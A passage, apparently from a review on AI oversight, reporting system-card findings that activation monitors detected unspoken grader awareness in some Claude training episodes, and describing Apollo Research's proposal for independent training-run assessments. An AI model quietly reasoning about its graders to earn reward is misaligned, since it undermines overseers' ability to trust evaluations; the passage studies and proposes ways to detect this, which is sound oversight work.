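Commercial developers have started to publish some of their own measurements. Besides OpenAI's reports, Højmark and colleagues cite two Anthropic system cards, the documents that accompany its model releases. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its training reward. This suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward, though possibly by helping it do the intended task.

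These disclosures depend on what each company chooses to measure and publish. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes giving independent assessors access to a training run's checkpoints, reward signals and SFT data. This access would supply most of what dose-response studies of commercial models lack, though Apollo has a stake in the proposal because it intends to offer such assessments. In the simplest version, the assessor sends a fixed set of tests and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints. In a more revealing pilot, the assessor and developer would choose neighbouring checkpoints that differ sharply in some trait, and the developer would share only the training data used between them.

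Apollo also wants developers to record what they changed during a run and why. A company that notices bad behaviour may repair a reward and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or add data to suppress the behaviour. Without that record, an assessor could mistake the effects of these repairs for the effect of a rising dose.
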